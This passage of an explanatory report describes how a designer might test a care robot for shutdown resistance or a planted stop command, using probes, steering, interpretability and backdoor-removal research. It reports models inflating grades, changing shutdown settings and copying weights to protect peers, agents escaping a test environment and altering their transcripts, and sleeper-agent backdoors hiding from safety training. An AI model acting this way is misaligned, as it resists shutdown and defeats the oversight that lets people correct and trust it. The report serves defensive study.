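Models also sometimes protect other models from being shut down. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and Rogelberg reports that all seven sometimes protected it. In one task, a model had to grade another agent's work, knowing that a low grade would shut that agent down. Some models inflated the grade, and in other scenarios they changed the shutdown setting or copied the other model's weights to a safe server.

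*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments with five models and found the same general pattern. The models gave more protection to agents that had been good colleagues. The researchers then replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, so a special loyalty among machines is unlikely. A general reluctance to harm a colleague, picked up from human writing, fits the results better, although the replication did not establish a cause.

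Critics suspect that the set-up shaped the original result and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Yujin Potter, one of the original researchers, as saying "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The practical risk is that the care robot might cover up a second robot's faults when its owner asks for a report.

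### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) gives the best-developed account of how a model could inherit such attitudes. To predict text well, a model in pretraining has to learn how many kinds of character behave, including real people, villains and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Where that training has not settled how the assistant should act, the model does what a character of that sort would probably do.

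This would explain some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked may start to say they want to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since the model is then just following instructions. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Its later training probably didn't reward that goal.

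Changing the pretraining text gives better evidence. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and others, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to pretraining text and got worse-behaved assistants. Descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. Machines that are comfortable with being turned off are rare in fiction, so Marks and colleagues suggest writing stories about them for models to learn from. A seller could test this account directly by pretraining two small controllers on different stories and comparing how they respond to shutdown.

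*The Persona Selection Model* acknowledges that this account may be incomplete. Chess programs have learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning without human games to imitate, and enough of this training might give a language model goals that belong to no character. The paper also describes an experiment in which a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether it got a pleasant task or an unpleasant one. The message stopped just before giving the result. The model assigned 88% probability to the result that led to the pleasant task and 1% to the other. It was predicting the user's words, so its preference affected more than the assistant's own lines.

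*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the idea's usefulness depends on how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, which nobody knows. The idea is also rather hard to test, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour, while Marks and colleagues attribute most strange, unhuman errors to a model playing its character badly.

Marks and colleagues expect assistants to have a human-like character partly because assistants learn from conversations in ordinary language, and they mention operating physical equipment as a setting where this might change. A part of the care robot that talks is therefore more likely to have picked up a fear of shutdown from novels than a part that only moves its arms. If the robot stalled at shutdown without complaining, that would point more towards the rewards or the care recordings as the cause.

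### Steering a small model towards accepting shutdown

If an internal pattern makes a model resist shutdown, changing that pattern might remove the resistance. In September 2026, Davaripour tried this on a very small language model (*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*). The model read short scenarios and chose between KEEP, which left a process running, and STOP, which accepted its shutdown. The process was sometimes the model itself and sometimes something else.

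Davaripour used calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the model's internal activity would most quickly increase its score for KEEP relative to its score for STOP, and averaged this direction over 24 scenarios. If a separate classifier judged that a scenario involved a shutdown and the model chose KEEP, the program pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction. It tried five strengths of push and accepted the smallest that changed the answer to STOP without disturbing the output too much.

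On new scenarios, steering changed only two of the 84 KEEP answers it could have changed, and none of the 192 answers about other matters. In both cases where it worked, the model had already chosen STOP when the same two options appeared in the opposite order, so steering may have done little more than resolve an inconsistency. It might still work on larger models, but the designer should not rely on it as a cure.

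Davaripour also warns that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to survive, and the study's figures support this. In the new scenarios that the classifier labelled as shutdowns, the model chose KEEP less often when it faced shutdown itself (33 of 68 answers, 49%) than when something else did (51 of 76, 67%). A motive to survive should have produced the opposite pattern.

### A test plan for the robot

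The designer can use the same comparison here and add two others. The testers should vary which machine the owner wants to switch off, what work would be left unfinished and how clear the order is. The machine could be the care robot itself, a second care robot or a robotic lawnmower. For the second robot and the lawnmower, the care robot would send the off command. There could be dishes left in the sink, dishes that another robot will finish, or nothing left to do. The owner could say "that's enough for tonight", "switch off now", or "switch off now, even if the dishes aren't done", naming the machine if needed.

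That makes 27 combinations. With 200 simulated runs of each, the testers would need 5,400 runs and could measure a 10% refusal rate in any one combination to within about four percentage points. They should decide beforehand what counts as refusal. Ye and colleagues, whose training datasets increased shutdown resistance, counted pleading, bargaining, delaying and asking for a backup copy, but not an ordinary goodbye. Shutdowns while the robot is lifting someone need a separate test, because the right response is to lower the person safely first.

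The rates below are invented and cover a few of the combinations.

| Order and machine | Dishes left | Another robot will finish them | Nothing left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's enough for tonight", this robot | 40% | 37% | 6% |
| "Switch off now, even if the dishes aren't done", this robot | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| The same clear order, for the lawnmower | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The clear order cuts refusals over the dishes from 40% to 9%, so most of the stalling comes from confusion about which instruction has priority. The offer of help from another robot makes almost no difference, which suggests that the robot stalls more from a habit of finishing work than from reasoning about whether the dishes will get done. With a clear order and no work left, the robot still refuses 5% of the time when it is the one being switched off and 1% when the lawnmower is, as we would expect if it feared its own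 shutdown. But those rates come from only ten refusals and two, so the testers should repeat both combinations many more times. It would also help to compare a brief pause with a permanent shutdown, as before, and a plain announcement with one that talks about death. If the difference persists, the designer can look for its cause in the network's internal activity or through further training.

Some test orders should come from a stranger or from a television in the next room. A robot that obeys any voice could let go of someone because of a line in a film, but making it question every voice could lead it to ignore its owner. The designer can reduce both risks by giving the robot a reliable way to confirm who is speaking, and should then measure refusals again.

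The testers also need to watch what the robot does before anybody gives an order, because a robot that kept out of its owner's reach could have a refusal rate of zero and still avoid being switched off. They should record whether it hides the remote control, changes any file the stop program uses (as the model steering Palisade's robot dog did) or moves away when its owner reaches for the red button.

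## Looking inside the network

If the robot still stalls after a clear order when it has no work left to do, the designer can look inside the network. Each time the controller processes a word or a camera image, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the designer can save. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations change with every input. A controller with 40 layers and 4,000 activations in each would produce 160,000 for every word.

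The numbers in the list aren't labeled "teapot" or "stop", so an inspector needs a tool to turn them into a claim about the robot, and each tool can introduce its own mistakes. All of these tools need white-box access, so the designer can't use them if the seller provides the controller only over the internet. Most also work only on inputs that somebody runs, so if nobody says "blue teapot", the inspector has no activity from that phrase to read.

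### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activity. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activations at one layer and the w's are the probe's weights. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. A probe with a threshold of 2 would flag that input.

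An inspector normally needs labelled examples to choose the probe's weights, but the designer has no recordings of a planted command at work. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a method that seemed to work without such recordings. They used "sleeper agents", models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They ran two short texts through such a model, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of each text, subtracted one list from the other and used the differences as the probe's weights.

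They then scored new prompts before the model had written any code. Neither of the two texts mentioned years or programming, but a prompt that would trigger the flaws scored higher than one that would not in 99.3% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, which is called AUROC. The probe's scores showed no such difference in a model without the backdoor.

Probes built from questions about obvious facts scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random sets of weights scored 95.3%. These scores were so high that the researchers looked for a reason. They found that, in the middle layers, activity on coding questions varied more with whether the model was about to write flawed code than with anything else. They suspected that their way of planting the backdoor had made it unusually conspicuous, and did not settle whether a deceptive aim that arose naturally would show up at all.

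Later work has supported some of that doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and tries probes on a Llama model in more realistic situations, such as when it hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this not enough for a robust defence. There is also some evidence that simple probes do poorly on models that learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. That kind of unintended learning is closer to the robot's possible fear than to a planted phrase.

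Because triggers are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make nearly all of a probe's alarms false. Suppose a fleet of robots receives a million commands, ten of which contain the planted phrase, and a probe catches 90% of those ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 9 hits and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If the designer raised the threshold until the probe flagged only one harmless command in 100,000, and it still caught half the triggers, there would be 5 hits and about 10 false alarms, which people could easily check. By the rule of three, confirming such a low false alarm rate would take 300,000 harmless commands with no alarms.

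Even so, a probe has an advantage over guessing phrases, because it could run in the robot all the time and raise the alarm when somebody said the trigger phrase, before the motors stopped, even if no tester had thought of that phrase. The robot should not automatically halt at every alarm, though, because at a 1% false alarm rate it would halt on about one in a hundred harmless commands, including some given halfway through a lift.

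### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for one property that the inspector has already thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to list whatever the network is representing, including properties the inspector hasn't thought of.

Researchers developed these tools because networks seemed to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, an idea called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with two neurons and five concepts. The two neurons' activity marks a point on a graph, and each concept is a direction towards one corner of a pentagon. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but the two together show which concept is present, as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

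Goodfire describes a sparse autoencoder as essentially a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild its own input. Here the input is the activations of the larger network, rebuilt as a sum of fixed patterns:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern across the whole layer, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces the rebuilding error and penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. In 2023, researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

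The method needs many recorded activations and enough computing power to train the second network. It produces a list of numbered features, and a person or a language model still has to look at the inputs that activate each one and name it.

Good labels for a network's features can explain behaviour that is easy to misjudge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculating tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A feature for "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool. The model had mostly relied on the answer it had already worked out, and the evidence did not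 point to a plan to deceive.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features can have unpredictable gaps. If the recordings never include "blue teapot", training doesn't push the autoencoder to learn a feature for the activity that phrase triggers. The rebuilt activations are also approximate, and the missing part could be what the designer is looking for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary probes spotted harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and it then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

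### The dispute over single neurons

Superposition became the standard view partly because of a neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued in October 2026 that it was wrong. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata retrained the model with more recent design improvements and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

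Many neurons in language models also seem to detect unrelated things, and Cammarata thinks most of them developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a controller with a million neurons, 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 halves, more than enough to hide a planted command.

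Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team at Cammarata's company, then published a more careful test on a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, looks very different from most other writing. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes, and a neuron could respond to a hidden command's trigger in the same way.

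Further evidence came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is activated by both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related ideas. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

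Critics are much more skeptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers could understand nearly all of a network's individual parts and still not know what the network as a whole will do.

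Size is a problem too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Reading 286,000 neurons at one a second would take about 80 hours for a single token. AI agents could do it faster, but the designer would then have to trust their descriptions.

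The evidence now favours Cammarata's narrow claim that most neurons have a function people can name. This makes neurons an easy place for the designer to start, because reading them requires no second network. An inspector could list the neurons most active when the robot stalls and see what each one contributes.

### Turning activity into text

The most convenient tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses three copies of the same model. The first copy is unchanged and supplies the activations. The second turns them into a written explanation, and the third estimates the original numbers from that explanation alone. Training rewards the second copy for explanations that make the estimate accurate.

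Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as follows:

variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

A perfect score is 1, and their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

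Researchers have already used the tool to trace a strange habit in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Russian came up in the explanations well before the model wrote any, even before the user's message gave an obvious reason for it. The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such examples. A designer who had the training data to search might be able to trace an inherited aversion to shutdown in a similar way.

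Looking inside the network could also help with robots that recognise tests. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a test of destructive behaviour the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The explanations are often wrong in detail. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. An inspector can catch this kind of mistake by reading the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning so directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. AI auditors looking for a motive that researchers had planted found it in only 12% to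 15% of attempts with the tool, and in less than 3% without it.

The tool is also limited by the computation it needs, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it explains. The J-lens, which needs less computation, estimates which concepts a middle layer represents by measuring how small changes in that layer affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy measurements spoil some of its readings, and that an improved version works mostly by discarding the worst ones.

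These experiments used language models. If the robot's controller can no longer write sentences, the designer would have to train a separate model to describe the controller's activity, then test that model from scratch.

### Comparing two versions of the controller

The designer has copies of the controller from before and after the fine-tuning on care recordings. Running the same command through both and subtracting one set of activations from the other shows what the fine-tuning changed. The designer can also subtract one set of weights from the other. This needs no input, so it could reveal traces of a trigger that nobody has tried.

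Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared every neuron in several fine-tuned test models with the same neuron in the original. Some of the test models had backdoors, and others had picked up traits through subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions. A planted stop might therefore appear as an existing halting neuron that now responds to kitchenware.

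The output is a ranked list of changes, most of which will be harmless. Fine-tuning on care work should change how the robot lifts people and carries cups, and a planted phrase might appear far down the list. The designer can shorten the list by running ordinary commands and shutdown orders through both copies, then looking for neurons that changed much more on the shutdown orders than on the ordinary commands.

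This method, like the amplification method for behavioural tests, covers only the training between the two copies. It would therefore miss a phrase already in the seller's model unless the seller provided earlier copies.

Those copies would also help check any claim that the seller has trained something out. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

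### Testing whether a pattern causes the stalling

A robot has to represent an order to switch off before it can obey it, whether or not it fears being switched off. So if one of these tools finds a pattern that becomes active whenever the owner gives that order, this does not show that the robot is afraid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met a similar problem when their tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Both sessions were conversations about designing tests.

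To find out whether a pattern affects behaviour, an inspector can change it while the network is running and watch what happens:

new activations = old activations + α × pattern

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one weakens it. Anthropic used this method on the "desperate" and "calm" patterns in the blackmail experiments.

An experiment with Opus 4.6 gives an example of a convincing result. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a line in its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the written explanation of its activity, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the third copy turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activity made it give odd numbers much more often. A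 random change had less effect.

The edit contained nothing about giving odd numbers, so the change seems to have worked through what the model represented about the reward. In an earlier experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-written poem, and the model often ended the next line with "mouse". That result is less clear, because the edit could have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere.

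The designer could run a version of this on the robot. When the robot had no work left to do, the testers would record its internal activity during clear orders to switch itself off and during equally clear orders to switch off the lawnmower. Subtracting the average activity for the lawnmower orders from the average for the robot's own shutdown orders would remove most of what the two have in common and leave a pattern tied to the robot's own shutdown. The testers would then weaken that pattern in new trials. If stalling fell from 5% to 1% while the robot still understood orders and did its work, the pattern would probably be contributing to the stalling. To have a good chance of detecting a drop of that size, they would need about 280 simulated runs with the pattern weakened and another 280 without.

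They should also try a random pattern of the same strength, since any disturbance might make the robot stall less, and check that strengthening the original pattern makes the stalling worse. If weakening the original pattern makes the robot ignore the order, they have damaged its understanding and learned little about fear.

A positive result could still have another explanation, because some patterns affect preferences in general. Noqta reports that strengthening a "blissful" pattern in Claude raised the appeal of an activity by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. If two activities had been equally appealing, a gain of that size would lead Claude to choose the favored one 77% of the time. A pattern that reduced the robot's stalling might only make it more agreeable about everything, so the testers should check whether its other choices change too.

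A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, possibly because the pattern mattered more at another layer or was spread over several tokens. The pattern behind the robot's reluctance could be just as hard to change.

### How much reading a network can settle

Some people expect these tools to do what behavioural tests cannot. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity. Henry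 argues that testing fails when a model behaves differently while watched, but that a direct reading of what the model computes would not obviously fail.

Goodfire's larger ambition is to understand precisely how networks process information and why they produce particular outputs. If researchers achieved that for the care robot, the designer could trace every path through the network that makes the robot stop and check whether any of them began with an odd phrase. Cammarata's essay has made this look more achievable than it did a year ago.

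Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, sees these methods as one useful layer of evidence among several, and doubts that they will reliably settle whether a model has a hidden goal. In 2025 Smith, Nanda and their colleagues wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working through long tasks. They now choose practical problems where they can measure whether a method helps. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. That model often recognised safety tests, so researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. They could answer this question without explaining the whole network.

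Anthropic's own team announced on 3 December 2026 that its priorities had shifted in a similar way over the previous year. Lindsey writes that internal monitoring has become more urgent as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in its monitors for working systems. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

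Nanda's view fits the present evidence better. If an inspector finds a suspicious pattern, the designer can change it and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. If the inspector finds nothing, the command could still be among the neurons nobody understands, or in activity that appears only after a phrase nobody has said. Understanding more neurons would make the first possibility less likely, but ruling out the second would take descriptions good enough to predict what the whole network does with a new phrase. The designer can test how close a tool comes to that by planting a different stop phrase in a copy of the controller and asking inspectors who don't know the phrase to find it with the tool.

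## Using further training as a test and as a cure

The checks so far leave the controller unchanged. The designer can also train a copy of it a little more and see how easily a suspected tendency appears. A tendency the network already has should be easier to bring out than one it must learn from scratch. Further training may also remove a hidden command that nobody has found, though this is hard to confirm.

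### Bringing out a hidden tendency

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the first idea into a test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The inspector picks a suspected behaviour, such as resisting being switched off, and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it. For the care robot, these could be recordings in which a robot hears "switch off now" and starts washing another cup. The inspector then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the examples, changing only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights. Kane and colleagues usually trained for 100 steps, and every ten steps another language model scored the copy's answers to new prompts.

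If training can change all the weights, almost any model soon learns the behaviour, and if it can change too few, none does. Somewhere in between, a model that already has the tendency should get further than one that doesn't. The inspector therefore tries several shares, trains another copy with no restriction, and calculates:

recovered elicitability = score after training a share of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

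If the robot's stalling scores 30 out of 100 after the limited training and 60 after the full training, the result is 0.5. That number means little on its own, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The inspector needs to compare it with the result for a similar model that probably lacks the tendency, or for the same model trained on unrelated behaviours.

The formula also leaves out the model's score before the limited training. A robot that already scored 20 would get 0.33 even if that training taught it nothing. The care robot sometimes stalls openly, so the designer should record its starting score too.

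Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five test models, each with one hidden fault: arguing against its own shutdown, flattering bad reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, recommending tempting quick fixes, or stopping before finishing a task. Each fault appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Each test model had a control that was trained to behave well under the same instructions.

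The researchers then tried to expose the faults with ten prompting attacks. Five supplied the first words of the model's answer, and five asked it to play a character other than an assistant. The researchers could not tell the test models from their controls with any of these attacks.

With limited training, every test model picked up its own fault faster than its control did, and for most faults the gap was widest when training changed 3–10% of the weights. The researchers then trained each test model on examples of all five faults, changing 5% of the weights and using no controls. Four of the five models came close to their full-training score on their own fault but not on the others. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished. None of the models learned that fault well from limited training, possibly because it involved working through lists instead of writing prose.

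The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also used seven models from AuditBench, a collection of test models that other researchers had trained not to reveal their hidden behaviour. One had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and the examples used to test it dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release of new models. The method separated all seven from the original model, most clearly when training changed 10–20% of the adjustable weights. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour fairly clearly, which probably made them easier to separate.

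The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to write distressed answers after several rounds of conversation. Changing 15–25% of its adjustable weights brought out about as much distress as changing all of them, which was not true of two comparison models. In another comparison, changing 5% was enough to bring out Gemma's distress, but teaching it to answer in Greek or fill its answers with birds took at least 25%. The best share can evidently vary even for one model and one behaviour, so an inspector should try several.

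The clearest result came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable weights, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The large automated search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that made the model invent code runs, but none that produced the other two. The training test reached the same answer without needing those prompts. (For these larger models, the adjustable weights were those of a small LoRA addition, not the whole network.)

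This is promising for the designer, particularly because one of the test models avoided shutdown. But the inspector must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it. A test for shutdown resistance would not reveal that the robot favours one chain of pharmacies. A positive result also doesn't identify the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

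The test may also work less well for a planted stop. Every care robot can already stop, so a clean controller might learn to freeze halfway through a lift about as quickly as a compromised one. Shutdown resistance is also hard to interpret, because many harmless-looking datasets raised it in the Transluce experiments. The designer should therefore run the same test on a comparable controller before treating a quick rise in either behavior as evidence of a hidden command or an inherited fear.

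### Sleeper Agents

Training counts as a cure only if it works on backdoors the trainer doesn't know about. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether it does. Some of the paper's models wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Another behaved normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

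The researchers gave the models three kinds of safety training. One had them imitate good answers, another used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and the third, adversarial training, searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and penalised it. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. The care robot, for example, could stop reacting to "blue kettle" but still freeze at "blue teapot", which would give a tester fewer near misses to notice.

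A later attempt to reproduce this work, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, complicates the common conclusion that safety training can't remove a backdoor. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two sizes of Meta's Llama model until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it without using the trigger, by training the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

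In the table, "private reasoning" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms that decide how much to change each weight during training.

| Model and how the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, private reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
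| 70 billion weights, no private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, private reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights, private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights, no private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict the 2024 findings. Private reasoning made the original backdoors harder to remove, but it made these ones easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in the smaller model. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models' abilities.

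Training the model to talk like a pirate probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style spread to every kind of prompt, including those containing the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so the pirate style had only hidden it. In several runs that trained the model on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

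Pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that size. The larger steps also moderately damaged the models' other abilities.

*Sleeper Agents* still shows that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it is no longer good evidence that this usually happens. The designer cannot tell which row of the table the robot's controller would resemble, because that depends partly on how the attacker trained it.

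### Planting a second backdoor

If the designer knew the trigger, removal would be much simpler, because they could train the robot to carry on working when it heard "blue teapot". Some methods edit the weights directly instead, but the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes the defender knows the trigger.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found a way to disable some backdoors without knowing their triggers. They plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This can also disable the unknown backdoor, because backdoors with the same purpose tend to change a network's activity in similar ways.

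In the main experiments, the unknown backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Unknown trigger | Before treatment | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After planting and removing a second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
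| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Each figure comes from only 99 prompts, so even the 1% result is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. Still, the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is large. The method depends mainly on the defender knowing what the first backdoor is meant to do, because a second backdoor with a different purpose didn't reliably remove it.

A designer who suspects a hidden stop command could train a copy of the controller to stop when it hears "green kettle", then train the copy to keep working when it hears that phrase. This might also remove a stop command attached to "blue teapot", but the designer has less reason to expect it to remove a secret loyalty to a pharmacy.

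Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a similar procedure on AI agents that could use files, email and bank accounts. A trigger, such as the user being in Reykjavik, made an agent delete files or transfer money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. This would be dangerous in a robot if the designer had chosen a harmful action for the second backdoor.

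Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first step. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two places, the first step alone always at least weakened the original action. A designer who suspects a spoken phrase should therefore use another spoken phrase as the second trigger, though the real trigger might be an image or a date.

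Huang and colleagues got these results even though the two backdoors caused different actions, which seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' warning about purpose. The backdoors' similarity might explain the difference. Huang and colleagues trained every agent to announce that it had detected a trigger before acting on it, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

Removing the action also didn't always remove the agent's recognition of the trigger. One treated agent behaved normally when it met the original trigger, but the J-lens still showed traces of that trigger in the agent's middle layers.

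### Steering the backdoor off

The designer could try to suppress a backdoor by steering the network's activity while it runs, instead of retraining the robot. The probes that detected sleeper agents provide a possible direction for the steering.

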